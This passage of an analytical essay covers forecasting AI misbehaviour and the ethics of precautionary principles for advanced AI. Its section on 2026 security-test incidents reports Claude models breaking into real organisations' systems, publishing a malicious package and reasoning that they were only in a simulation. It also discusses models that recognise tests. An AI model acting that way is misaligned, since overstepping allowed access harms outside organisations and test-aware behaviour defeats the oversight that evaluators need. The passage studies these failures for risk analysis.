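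The effect does not always grow smoothly either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) varied the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's fine-tuning data. The average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with that share, but on some questions misalignment appeared abruptly at a threshold, or peaked and then fell. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this rapid correction disappeared when the researchers evened out the lengths of the training answers. The signals they tracked inside the models did not reliably coincide with the change in behaviour.

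Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping early avoided the problem in five of the seven training runs that went wrong, while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill the model was learning. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work. Even when it works, the developer has to test the model repeatedly during training to know when to stop, so early stopping is a way to correct the problem rather than predict it.

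### Forecasts from the training data

Some researchers now try to predict the problem before training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared how the original model represents a test question internally with how it represents the fine-tuning examples. The closer the question was to the examples, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure probably overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer, because the team calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 questions and used whichever layer of the network gave the best result.

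Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set a more practical test. Given a model, a dataset and a type of misbehaviour, a forecaster must predict whether fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the misbehaviour significantly more common. Leading AI models did little better than guessing when asked directly. The team then built a system in which one model rates the dataset for warning signs and a statistical formula combines those ratings with past results. On a test set with equal numbers of cases with and without a significant increase, the system was right 69.7 per cent of the time, even though the models in the test were stronger than any it had been trained on.

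Most cases in practice are good, and only about 22 per cent of those in the original test set went wrong. If the system is equally accurate on good and bad cases, out of 100 cases it would catch 15 of the 22 bad ones, miss 7, and raise 24 false alarms. That would help in deciding which datasets to inspect, but not in declaring one safe. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasting signals to clean real training data, the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

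### Scaling laws and specific abilities

Developers are much better at predicting a new model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Loss tends to follow a formula known as a scaling law:

L = E + aC^(−b)

C is the computing power used in training, E is a floor that more computing power cannot lower, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from small models. If b is 0.05, using ten times the computing power multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. OpenAI used this approach to predict GPT-4's final loss from training runs with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power.

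But the danger comes from particular abilities, and these can change much faster than the loss. Suppose a laboratory procedure has 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time. It completes the whole procedure with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. A better model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes it with probability 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent. Someone who looked only at completed procedures would see the ability appear suddenly.

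*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily as models grow, while others level off or get worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Better measurements, such as scoring each step separately, remove only some of this irregularity.

Predictions improve when researchers estimate what the best models can achieve with a given amount of computing power. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) drew a curve for each of six benchmarks that 98 per cent of existing models fell below, then checked it against newer models. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98 per cent. The clearest exception was mathematics, where models kept getting better without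 more computing power. A dangerous ability might follow either pattern, and a developer would have to observe several generations of models to know which.

### Predicting how often a model will misbehave

A developer can also predict how often a model will behave in a certain way without predicting each action. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They had a new model write the next reply in anonymised past conversations, and used the rate of bad replies to predict the rate in real use after release. The predicted and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

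The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. The team predicted 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. In a comparison the team had registered in advance, the method did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did better for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which developers most need to know about.

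These are rates for fairly common misbehaviour. The team's threshold for detecting new kinds was about 3 cases per 100,000, far too high to detect a catastrophe that a regulator might limit to one case in millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted rarer behaviour by measuring how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer and extrapolating from the most dangerous ones. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many questions as they had tested. This method could greatly reduce the testing that a low limit requires, provided later users ask similar questions, which attackers looking for a weakness may not do.

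### Models that recognise tests

Any such estimate also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would in use. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. Anthropic said in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one automated audit.

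More realistic tests help. Williams and colleagues found that models showed far fewer signs of recognising a test when it consisted of real past conversations, about as few as in actual use. But a developer cannot replay conversations about tasks that no earlier model could do, and those are often the tasks that make a new model dangerous.

### The security-test incidents of 2026

In 2026 several models did real damage while stating that they were in a test. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each exercise the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration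 error had given it access.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a real security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although in most reruns it carried on.

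In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later decided it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuing its task. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything.

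Anthropic's testing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The company had seen milder forms of both faults, but it had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. Anthropic had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training on respecting boundaries. The version without that training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and staff found this version more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the extra training a mistake.

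Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could reproduce the behaviour easily. In a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke harmful actions and the models sometimes correctly identified the scenario as a simulation.

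These models acted worse when they took their surroundings to be simulated, so tests may exaggerate the danger they pose in ordinary use. Such a model becomes dangerous, however, if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has the opposite problem, and will look safer than it is. In both cases, the test result depends on what the model believes about its situation, which developers can only partly control.

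### Effects on society

Predicting a model's effects on society also requires predicting what people will do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists could. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but nearly a decade later American hospitals were still short of radiologists.

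In the pathogen example, one could estimate yearly deaths by multiplying the number of people who try each year to make a pathogen with the model's help, the chance that the help makes an attempt succeed, and the deaths from each success. If each figure could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low. Tests of the model can improve only the second figure. The number of attempts depends on motives and policing, and the deaths from each success depend on vaccines and hospitals, all of which may change after the model's release.

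### The predictions risk management needs

Risk management seldom needs to predict individual actions, just as a champagne producer does not need to know which bottle will burst. It needs rates of misbehaviour and the other three kinds of prediction:

| Prediction | What a developer needs it for | What is available now |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of misbehaviour | Checking whether safeguards work well enough | Fair estimates for common problems in familiar uses |
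| Outcomes | Judging how much harm a system could do in pursuit of a task | Reliable forecasts only where the goal and setting are narrow |
| Abilities | Deciding whether to train a model, and preparing safeguards | Good forecasts of loss and some benchmarks, weaker ones for specific abilities |
| Effects on society | Comparing the total risk with an acceptance criterion | Rough estimates with very wide ranges |

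Developers can use these predictions to manage harms that are common and repairable. For example, a developer can estimate how often a chatbot will flatter its users, release it, and correct the estimate within weeks. But the predictions can't show that the chance of a catastrophe is below a limit such as 1 in 10 million a year. METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a risk higher than the company had reported.

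Better forecasts of a model's abilities would help most, because developers could use them before training, when a dangerous model is easiest to give up. At present, developers usually learn whether a model has a dangerous ability by training it and then testing it. By then the hazard already exists, which is one reason some people would forbid systems that nobody can test safely.

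## What do precautionary principles require when no probabilities are known?

A precautionary principle calls for protection against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat is real or worked out how likely it is. Its supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators disregarded signs that it harmed the lungs because nobody had proved the connection, and by the time scientists had proved it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, traces the idea to West Germany in the 1970s, when the country faced acid rain and a polluted North Sea. The principle now has more than twenty definitions.

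Advanced AI poses a similar problem because neither developers nor their critics can show whether the chance of a catastrophe is above or below an acceptable limit.

### Rio and Wingspread

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the two best-known statements of the principle. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, states that when the environment faces serious or irreversible damage, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, calls for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

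The Rio Declaration's principle is much weaker, because it rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for inaction without requiring anyone to act. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that people who take no precautions still comply with it as long as they do not give that reason. If the same wording covered AI, a company could refuse a safeguard because it would annoy customers and still comply.

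Wingspread requires action, applies to harm of any size and does not mention cost. But it does not specify how much evidence makes something a threat or what counts as a precaution, and its main sentence leaves open who must act and who must pay. Turner and Hartzell list four kinds of precaution: giving up the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the harm, and preparing to repair it afterwards. A company that trained the pathogen model and paid for vaccine research could claim to have taken precautions, and so could a company that never trained it.

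### Three adjustable parts

As Turner and Hartzell explain, the philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the principle specifies a level of harm, a level of evidence that the activity could cause it, and a remedy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, treats all three as adjustable. One version he describes would ban any activity that might possibly lead to irreversible harm. Another would require some scientific evidence of irreversible harm, and would then replace the activity with a feasible alternative if one exists.

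Suppose a company's staff have a credible scientific argument that their next model could help someone start a pandemic that kills millions, but nobody has demonstrated that it could. Each row in the table below changes one part of the rule above it. "Manage" means the rule does not apply, so the company can train the model under ordinary risk management.

| Harm that triggers the rule | Evidence required | Remedy | Verdict on the model |
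|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of deaths | A demonstration with an existing model | Delay until tests show that safeguards work | Manage |
| Millions of deaths | A credible scientific argument | Delay until tests show that safeguards work | Delay |
| Millions of deaths | A credible scientific argument | Permanent ban | Do not build |
| Human extinction | A credible scientific argument | Permanent ban | Manage |

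The rule in the last row has the harshest remedy, yet it lets the company go ahead because the pandemic would not kill everyone. People who agree on all the facts about a model can therefore disagree about what precaution requires. Asking for more evidence also has a disadvantage because, as Turner and Hartzell observe, a principle meant for uncertain threats stops being useful if it applies only once the uncertainty has gone.

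According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall links the three parts: stronger evidence and a more serious threat call for a stronger remedy, and less evidence is needed to justify a remedy that is likely to produce more evidence. A temporary limit on AI that gives researchers time to study the danger would therefore be easier to justify than a permanent ban. Kaivanto gives the example of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a product under supervision for a limited time and on a limited scale. But a sandbox protects the public only if it contains the system, and in the security exercises of 2026 several models reached real computers that they were not supposed to be able to access.

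### Decision rules and the burden of proof

Each rule in the table is a decision rule, which determines what to do once someone supplies the facts. A burden-of-proof rule determines who must supply the facts and what happens if they are inconclusive.

Who bears the burden of proof can decide the outcome. METR's reviewers thought that the risk from Anthropic's July models was probably low, but that the company's report fell far short of ruling out dangerous misalignment. If critics must prove that the models are dangerous, development continues, because nobody has done so. If the company must show with high confidence that they are safe, development would stop on the same findings.

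A burden of proof also needs a standard for how much proof is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that developers would have to prove absolute safety, since most supporters want proof only up to some threshold. But Kaivanto quotes a 2002 version of the principle that would block a risky activity until "scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". No developer of a general-purpose system could meet that standard, which is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt, put by Kaivanto at more than 99 per cent confidence but less than 100.

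The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers, made by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, is that it gives them a reason to investigate whether their products are safe. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, they may prefer not to look. This argument is especially strong for AI, because developers have far more access to their models than their critics do. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden. Critics would first have to give some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company would then have to provide information about safety.

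Some opponents of precaution, such as the writer Adam Thierer, whom Kaivanto cites, would permit experiments with new technology unless critics make a compelling case that they will bring serious harm. Kaivanto's own proposal compares the expected loss from wrongly stopping a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. Regulators should stop the technology if wrongly allowing it has a much larger expected loss, allow it if wrongly stopping it does, and wait and monitor if neither is much larger. Monitoring makes sense only if it can help to tell dangerous systems from safe ones. The proposal gives little guidance to someone who has no probabilities, because expected losses depend on them.

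### Maximin and Gardiner's principle

Maximin is a decision rule that needs no probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with the following choice, which Sunstein quotes:

| | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | You receive $100 | Someone shoots you |
| Option B | You receive $50 | Someone slaps your wrist |

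In Gardiner's example, you know nothing about the chances. Maximin selects B, because its worst outcome, a slap, is better than A's worst outcome, a bullet. If you knew that the chance of a bullet was only one in ten million, and that B would almost certainly bring the slap, A might be the better choice.

Maximin would be absurd as a general rule, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is worse than that of staying at home. John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to choose principles for a just society, thought it reasonable only in special circumstances. Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle in *A core precautionary principle* (2006) and added a requirement that the threat be realistic. His principle calls for precaution when four conditions hold:

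- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about any gains above the minimum that precaution guarantees.
- The options that precaution rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threat is realistic.

When all four hold, refusing the risk looks sensible even if the odds are unknown, because the possible gain is small and the possible loss is very large.

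### Gardiner's conditions and superintelligence

The condition that no probabilities are known probably holds for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it, so there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability. Some people still feel able to give a range. Anyone who is sure that the chance of extinction is at least 1 per cent can object to building it without relying on maximin, because 1 per cent is far above the probability limits engineers set for much smaller accidents.

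Whether the threat is realistic is harder to judge. The philosopher David Resnik would judge a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power, analogy and precedent. There is no precedent for a system that escapes all human control, but there are analogies, such as the models that broke into real companies' computers while pursuing an assigned task. These analogies seem enough to treat the threat as credible, though not to say how likely it is. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic amounts to giving it a very low probability, which should be impossible if nobody knows anything about the probabilities.

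Almost everyone would find human extinction unacceptable. But Gardiner's conditions, as Steel lists them, also require precaution to guarantee something better. If all developers refrained from building superintelligence, nobody would die from it. If only one refrained, another might build it, so the worst outcome would be extinction whatever the first developer did. Under maximin, that developer would then have no reason to refrain. Gardiner's argument therefore supports a worldwide agreement much better than it supports restraint by a single company.

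The condition about gains is the most disputed. Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Someone with an incurable disease does not "care little" about a system that might find a cure, and neither do investors who hope to make a fortune from that system.

One defense of the condition is that a temporary halt would postpone most of the gains and lose only some of them, although how much harm the delay would do is disputed. Another is that narrower systems, such as models built only for drug research, might provide many of the same benefits. Both defenses are more convincing for a pause of a few years than for permanent renunciation, but patients who died during even a short pause would miss any treatments it delayed.

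The economist Jonathan Aldred defends the principle more boldly, interpreting the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Even enormous gains from superintelligence might then not justify the risk. People do not usually treat their own deaths this way, since they will take a small risk of death to go on holiday. Extinction may be different because it would kill everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk. But this is a moral claim that supporters of superintelligence can reject, so the principle cannot settle their dispute with its opponents.

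### Objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown, and he has answers to some of them.

One objection is that Gardiner's conditions make the principle trivial, since everyone would pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe. Real precautions are burdensome. Sunstein notes that removing the worst case for every pandemic might mean ordering people to stay at home day after day. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) argue in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that Gardiner's principle fails for this reason even for climate change, one of his own leading examples. Nobody knows in enough detail how to build a working energy system without greenhouse gas emissions in time, and some of the measures may carry catastrophic risks themselves.

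Steel adds that many decision rules agree with maximin when precaution means giving up very little, so its success in those cases does not show which rule to follow when precaution means giving up a lot. This is a serious weakness, but the conditions can still help people identify exactly what they disagree about. For superintelligence, that is mainly how important the gains are.

Economists have also objected that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk, because a person who follows it would give up any gain to avoid the slightest chance of the worst outcome. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes people know the chance is slight, which they don't under Knightian uncertainty. He accepts that the objection has some force when people know the chance is in a low range, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent.

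Sunstein also answers economists such as Milton Friedman, who denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, with the example of his two Labradors. The dogs make choices about cars and mysterious noises, and an observer could infer probabilities from those choices, but nobody would call those probabilities reliable.

Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say at least that a risk is between 1 and 5 per cent. He grants this but replies that exotic cases do arise and that people are living with some now. Superintelligence may be one. Even if regulators can put bounds on its risk, the bounds may be too far apart to help much.

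Past uses of maximin should also make its supporters cautious. Gardiner suggested that genetically modified crops met his conditions, and Jon Elster applied similar reasoning to nuclear power. Sunstein says both examples now look badly out of date. For the crops, he points to the value of cheap nutrition for very poor people, which someone applying the principle could easily underrate.

Another criticism is that no single rule can capture precaution. In *There is no core to precaution*, the philosopher Mariam Thalos compares precaution to navigation, with different practices suited to different stages, from noticing a problem to resolving it. For AI, this could mean using one rule to decide whether to train a model and another to decide whether to release it.

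### Weighing payoffs without probabilities

Sunstein thinks people who don't know the probabilities can still compare the sizes of the possible gains and losses, so they don't have to choose between maximin and guesswork. Suppose a cautious option pays 10 at best and −5 at worst, while a bold option pays 15 at best and −6 at worst. Someone following maximin would choose the cautious option because −5 is better than −6, even though this means giving up 5 units of possible gain to avoid 1 unit of possible loss.

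Whether that is sensible depends on what the units mean. If 15 is much better than 10, and people care little about the difference between −5 and −6, Sunstein sees no need to choose the cautious option. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin becomes much more attractive.

A short calculation shows why the sizes help. Let p be the chance that things go badly, and assume it is the same for both options. The bold option then does better on average if

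5(1 − p) > p

which is true whenever p is less than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Someone who does not know p at all can still see that the bold option has the higher average unless the bad outcome is very likely. In another of Sunstein's examples, a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and losses of $10 million at worst. Maximin would ban it, but by the same calculation a ban does better on average only if the chance of the bad outcome is above 99.5 per cent.

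Superintelligence is a harder case because the loss is so large. Suppose that extinction would be k times as bad as the hoped-for gains would be good, and that not building would leave things as they are. Building then does better on average only if the chance of extinction is below 1/(k + 1). That limit is about 9 per cent if k is 10 and about 0.1 per cent if k is 1,000. People disagree about k, partly because they disagree about how much the lives of future generations matter. Sunstein accepts that his method works only where people can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. For superintelligence, the calculation cannot settle whether to build, but it shows how low someone must believe the risk is to justify building for a given k.

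Two cautious rules can conflict on the same payoffs. Under minimax regret, people choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between what they get and the best they could have got in the same circumstances. In the example with 10 and 15, the greatest possible regret is 5 for the cautious option and 1 for the bold one, so the rule selects the bold option. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. Supporters of building and of restraint can therefore each call their choice precautionary, depending on which rule they follow.

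Sunstein also warns against applying maximin to one hazard at a time. A society that faces twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability might spend everything on eliminating one of them and have nothing left for a less severe but still terrible event with a 90 per cent chance of happening. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He does not specify which measures, but his warning about lost gains suggests that they would often stop short of a ban.

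### Buchak's two foundations

People can also give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes two reasons to do so. The first is ambiguity-aversion, where people who cannot give precise probabilities decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is risk-avoidance, a preference for safety that applies even when people know the probabilities exactly.

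The difference matters if further research produces a precise and reliable estimate of the risk. A case for restraint based on ambiguity-aversion would then become weaker, unless the estimate is high, while a case based on risk-avoidance could survive even a fairly low estimate. Buchak considers risk-avoidance the better foundation because it identifies the ethical facts that ought to matter to supporters of precaution.

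Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, shows how the extra weight works. For an option with two possible outcomes, the calculation is

value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and r(p) is the weight the person gives it. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, r(p) is p. A risk-avoidant person uses a smaller weight, such as p^2.5.

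In Buchak's illustration, unrestricted emissions bring a 5 per cent chance of a climate disaster, which has a value of −10,000 for future people, and a 95 per cent chance of an outcome with a value of 500. Limits on emissions cut the chance of disaster to 1 per cent, but they reduce the value of the better outcome to 0. The formula gives these results:

| Policy | Ordinary expected value | Value when r(p) = p^2.5 |
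|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted emissions | −25 | About −764 |
| Limits on emissions | −100 | About −248 |

Ordinary expected value favours unrestricted emissions, while Buchak's risk-avoidant calculation favours limits. Maximin ranks the two policies equally because the worst outcome is −10,000 under both. The ability to rank policies with the same worst outcome is an important advantage of Buchak's approach for AI, where one company's restraint may lower the risk of catastrophe without removing it.

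With this weighting, a person gives 82 per cent of the weight to the worse half of the possible outcomes. Buchak tentatively suggests that this is close to the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. She considers maximin unreasonable because it gives no weight to the chance of doing well.

A person may take risks with their own life that they should not take with someone else's. Buchak argues that people choosing for others whose attitude to risk they don't know should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. A driver whose back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them, but not to repair the belts first and arrive late. By this reasoning, an AI developer should not assume that the public shares its appetite for risk.

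The argument has two limits when applied to AI. First, it needs at least rough probabilities. Buchak leaves open how groups should decide when these are imprecise or disputed, although people may still agree that the chance of disaster is high enough to justify precaution. Second, she leaves open what to do when a policy could be wonderful for some people and terrible for others. Superintelligence might be wonderful or terrible for the same people, and being very cautious on their behalf could deny them benefits that many of them would have gambled for.

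### Whether precaution forbids every option

Because precautions can be dangerous too, a principle that requires a remedy against any merely possible catastrophe can contradict itself. Manson considered such a "catastrophe principle" and, as Turner and Hartzell explain, compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because disbelief might bring eternal suffering. For all anyone knows, God might instead punish people who believe only as a precaution. Similarly, a superintelligence might kill everyone, but so might a plague that only a superintelligence could have stopped. The principle would therefore forbid both building the superintelligence and not building it.

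Sunstein made a similar charge in 2005 against strong precautionary principles, which he said would paralyse regulators because both regulating and not regulating carry risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his objection assumes the principle applies to every risk, however small, and that the dangers on each side are about equal. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and in many past cases inaction did much more harm than action would have.

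Martin Peterson made a mathematical version of the charge in 2006, arguing that precautionary decision rules contradict other reasonable principles of choice. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extended Peterson's proof to cases where people cannot compare every likelihood or every value. One of Stewart's results concerns a rule that rejects whichever of two options is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and counts both as acceptable if they are equally likely to cause one.

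The trouble comes from how the rule treats ties. Suppose that two research plans are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, but the second is more likely to lead to a cure. The rule permits both, although anyone who wants a cure should insist on the second. A defender could break ties by comparing gains, but Stewart proves a similar conflict for another version of the principle that doesn't cover ties. These results are a good reason not to use precaution as a complete theory of choice, but they are less damaging to a principle that people apply to a few extreme threats and combine with other considerations.

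Steel offers the most developed reply to the charge of contradiction. He rejects the view that precaution should apply only above a fixed level of evidence, because the evidence that a precaution causes harm may reach that level too. He also rejects the view that people should consider only the danger they set out to prevent. Doctors who give antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection, for example, still have to consider that heavy use breeds resistant bacteria.

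Steel argues that precautions must be proportionate, which he defines by two tests. Under the consistency test, the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. Under the efficiency test, people should choose the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test. He adds a general requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. In practice, people choose a safety target and then look for the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice.

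If the aim is to avoid human extinction, the bare possibility of extinction is too low a standard for requiring precautions, because both superintelligence and a ban on it could conceivably end in extinction. A higher standard might require a credible scientific account of how the extinction would happen. Supporters of a temporary worldwide halt can argue that superintelligence meets this standard and that the halt does not. Opponents would need an equally credible account of how the halt could lead to extinction, for example by leaving a secret project as the only one still running. If they succeed, the halt fails the consistency test, and its supporters must change the remedy, perhaps by adding inspections. If they do not, the efficiency test still favours a halt that ends when safeguards are ready over a permanent ban, if the halt protects people equally well.

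This reply avoids the contradiction, but its result depends heavily on the level of harm people choose. If only extinction counts, deaths from diseases that a superintelligence might have cured cannot defeat the case for a halt, however many there are. The efficiency test considers such deaths only when comparing one precaution with another. If people set the level at millions of deaths, a long halt might itself exceed it, and the principle could again recommend both stopping and not stopping.

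## Does the possibility of irreversible harm justify waiting?

Irreversible harm is the basis of two separate arguments for restraint. The argument from ruin is that people should never risk an unrecoverable loss, such as human extinction. The argument from option value is that people should postpone a choice they cannot undo while they are still learning whether it would be a mistake. The second argument also applies to much smaller losses, but it no longer supports delay once there is nothing more to learn.

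### Local harm and ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) treat extinction as the largest-scale version of a gambler losing everything, after which the gambler can't keep playing to win it back. They argue that when such a loss is possible, precaution "is not Risk Management". The only strategy they accept is to avoid any action that could cause ruin, or to change the action so that it no longer could. They require whoever proposes the action to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

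The main points of their contrast are these:

| Risks to manage | Risks that call for precaution |
|---|---|
| The harm stays local | The harm spreads through a whole system |
| People can recover | The damage is permanent |
| The total comes from many independent events | One extreme event can outweigh all the others |
| Past cases show the size of the risk | Evidence of ruin comes too late to use |

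One person can own more than the poorest two billion people together, while no adult weighs as much as ten average adults. Statisticians say that wealth, unlike body weight, has a "fat tail". Farber (2012) explains in *Uncertainty* that the chances of extreme events are hard to estimate because such events rarely appear in the records. Taleb and his coauthors conclude that people who distrust scientists' models should take more precautions, since an unreliable model leaves more room for extreme outcomes.

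Taleb and colleagues apply the contrast to nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. A reactor accident can do great damage, but the damage is far from global and engineers have studied the risks at length. They therefore accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy, though they would want precaution if its use became very widespread. Modified crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. Farmers also grow the same variety over huge areas, so a single mistake could affect food supplies everywhere. Taleb and colleagues reject the reply that such crops reduce hunger, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

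The argument's weakness is that it requires little more than the ability to spread to establish a risk of ruin. A new gene could reach every maize field in the world without destroying the food supply, so the argument also needs a believable account of how the damage would happen. Without one, it would rule out many things that spread harmlessly.

The contrast is still useful for sorting the harms AI can cause. One system can pose risks of both kinds, and safeguards that are good enough to limit a chatbot's flattery may be far too weak to keep it from helping someone with a contagious pathogen.

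### How small risks of ruin accumulate

Suppose that each exposure to a risk has a probability p of causing ruin, and that the exposures are independent. The chance of surviving n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 10,000, the results are as follows:

| Exposures | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

Each exposure looks reasonable on its own, and anyone who accepts the first for that reason has the same reason to accept the next. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also warn against taking comfort in having survived so far, since surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

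This argument is strong against taking the same risk for ever, but weaker against taking it a few times. If developers released 25 models, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the total risk would be about 0.25 per cent. That may still be far too much risk to impose on everyone alive, but it does not make extinction close to inevitable.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves with each exposure, the chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 and so on, which never falls below about 98 per cent. In general, long-run survival remains possible if the risks add up to a finite total, which in this case is 2 per cent. If the risk falls too slowly, for example from 1 per cent to a half of 1 per cent, then a third, then a quarter, the total grows without limit and ruin is eventually certain, although the chance of surviving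 a million exposures is still 87 per cent.

To answer the argument from ruin, developers would need evidence that the risk falls quickly from one generation of models to the next, and present evidence does not establish this. METR's reviewers thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and that reason weakens as models improve. The risk will fall only if safeguards improve faster than the dangers grow.

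### Infinite losses

Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on repetition. They measure harm by its duration as well as its severity, so they treat the harm from extinction as infinite. Any nonzero probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite gain can offset.

This argument counts equally against restraint if restraint also carries some chance of ruin, for instance from a plague that only a superintelligence could have stopped. Building and not building would both have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation could not rank them, even if the chance of extinction were one in two for one option and one in a trillion for the other. Taleb and his coauthors themselves call such problems "ill-defined mathematically", although they mean this as a criticism of methods that rely on past evidence.

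Supporters of waiting could reply that some risks are practically zero. Life has survived trillions of natural variations over 3 billion years, which suggests that leaving nature alone is safe. But that record includes few years with nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which would still exist in a world without advanced AI. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to observe one that had ended in extinction.

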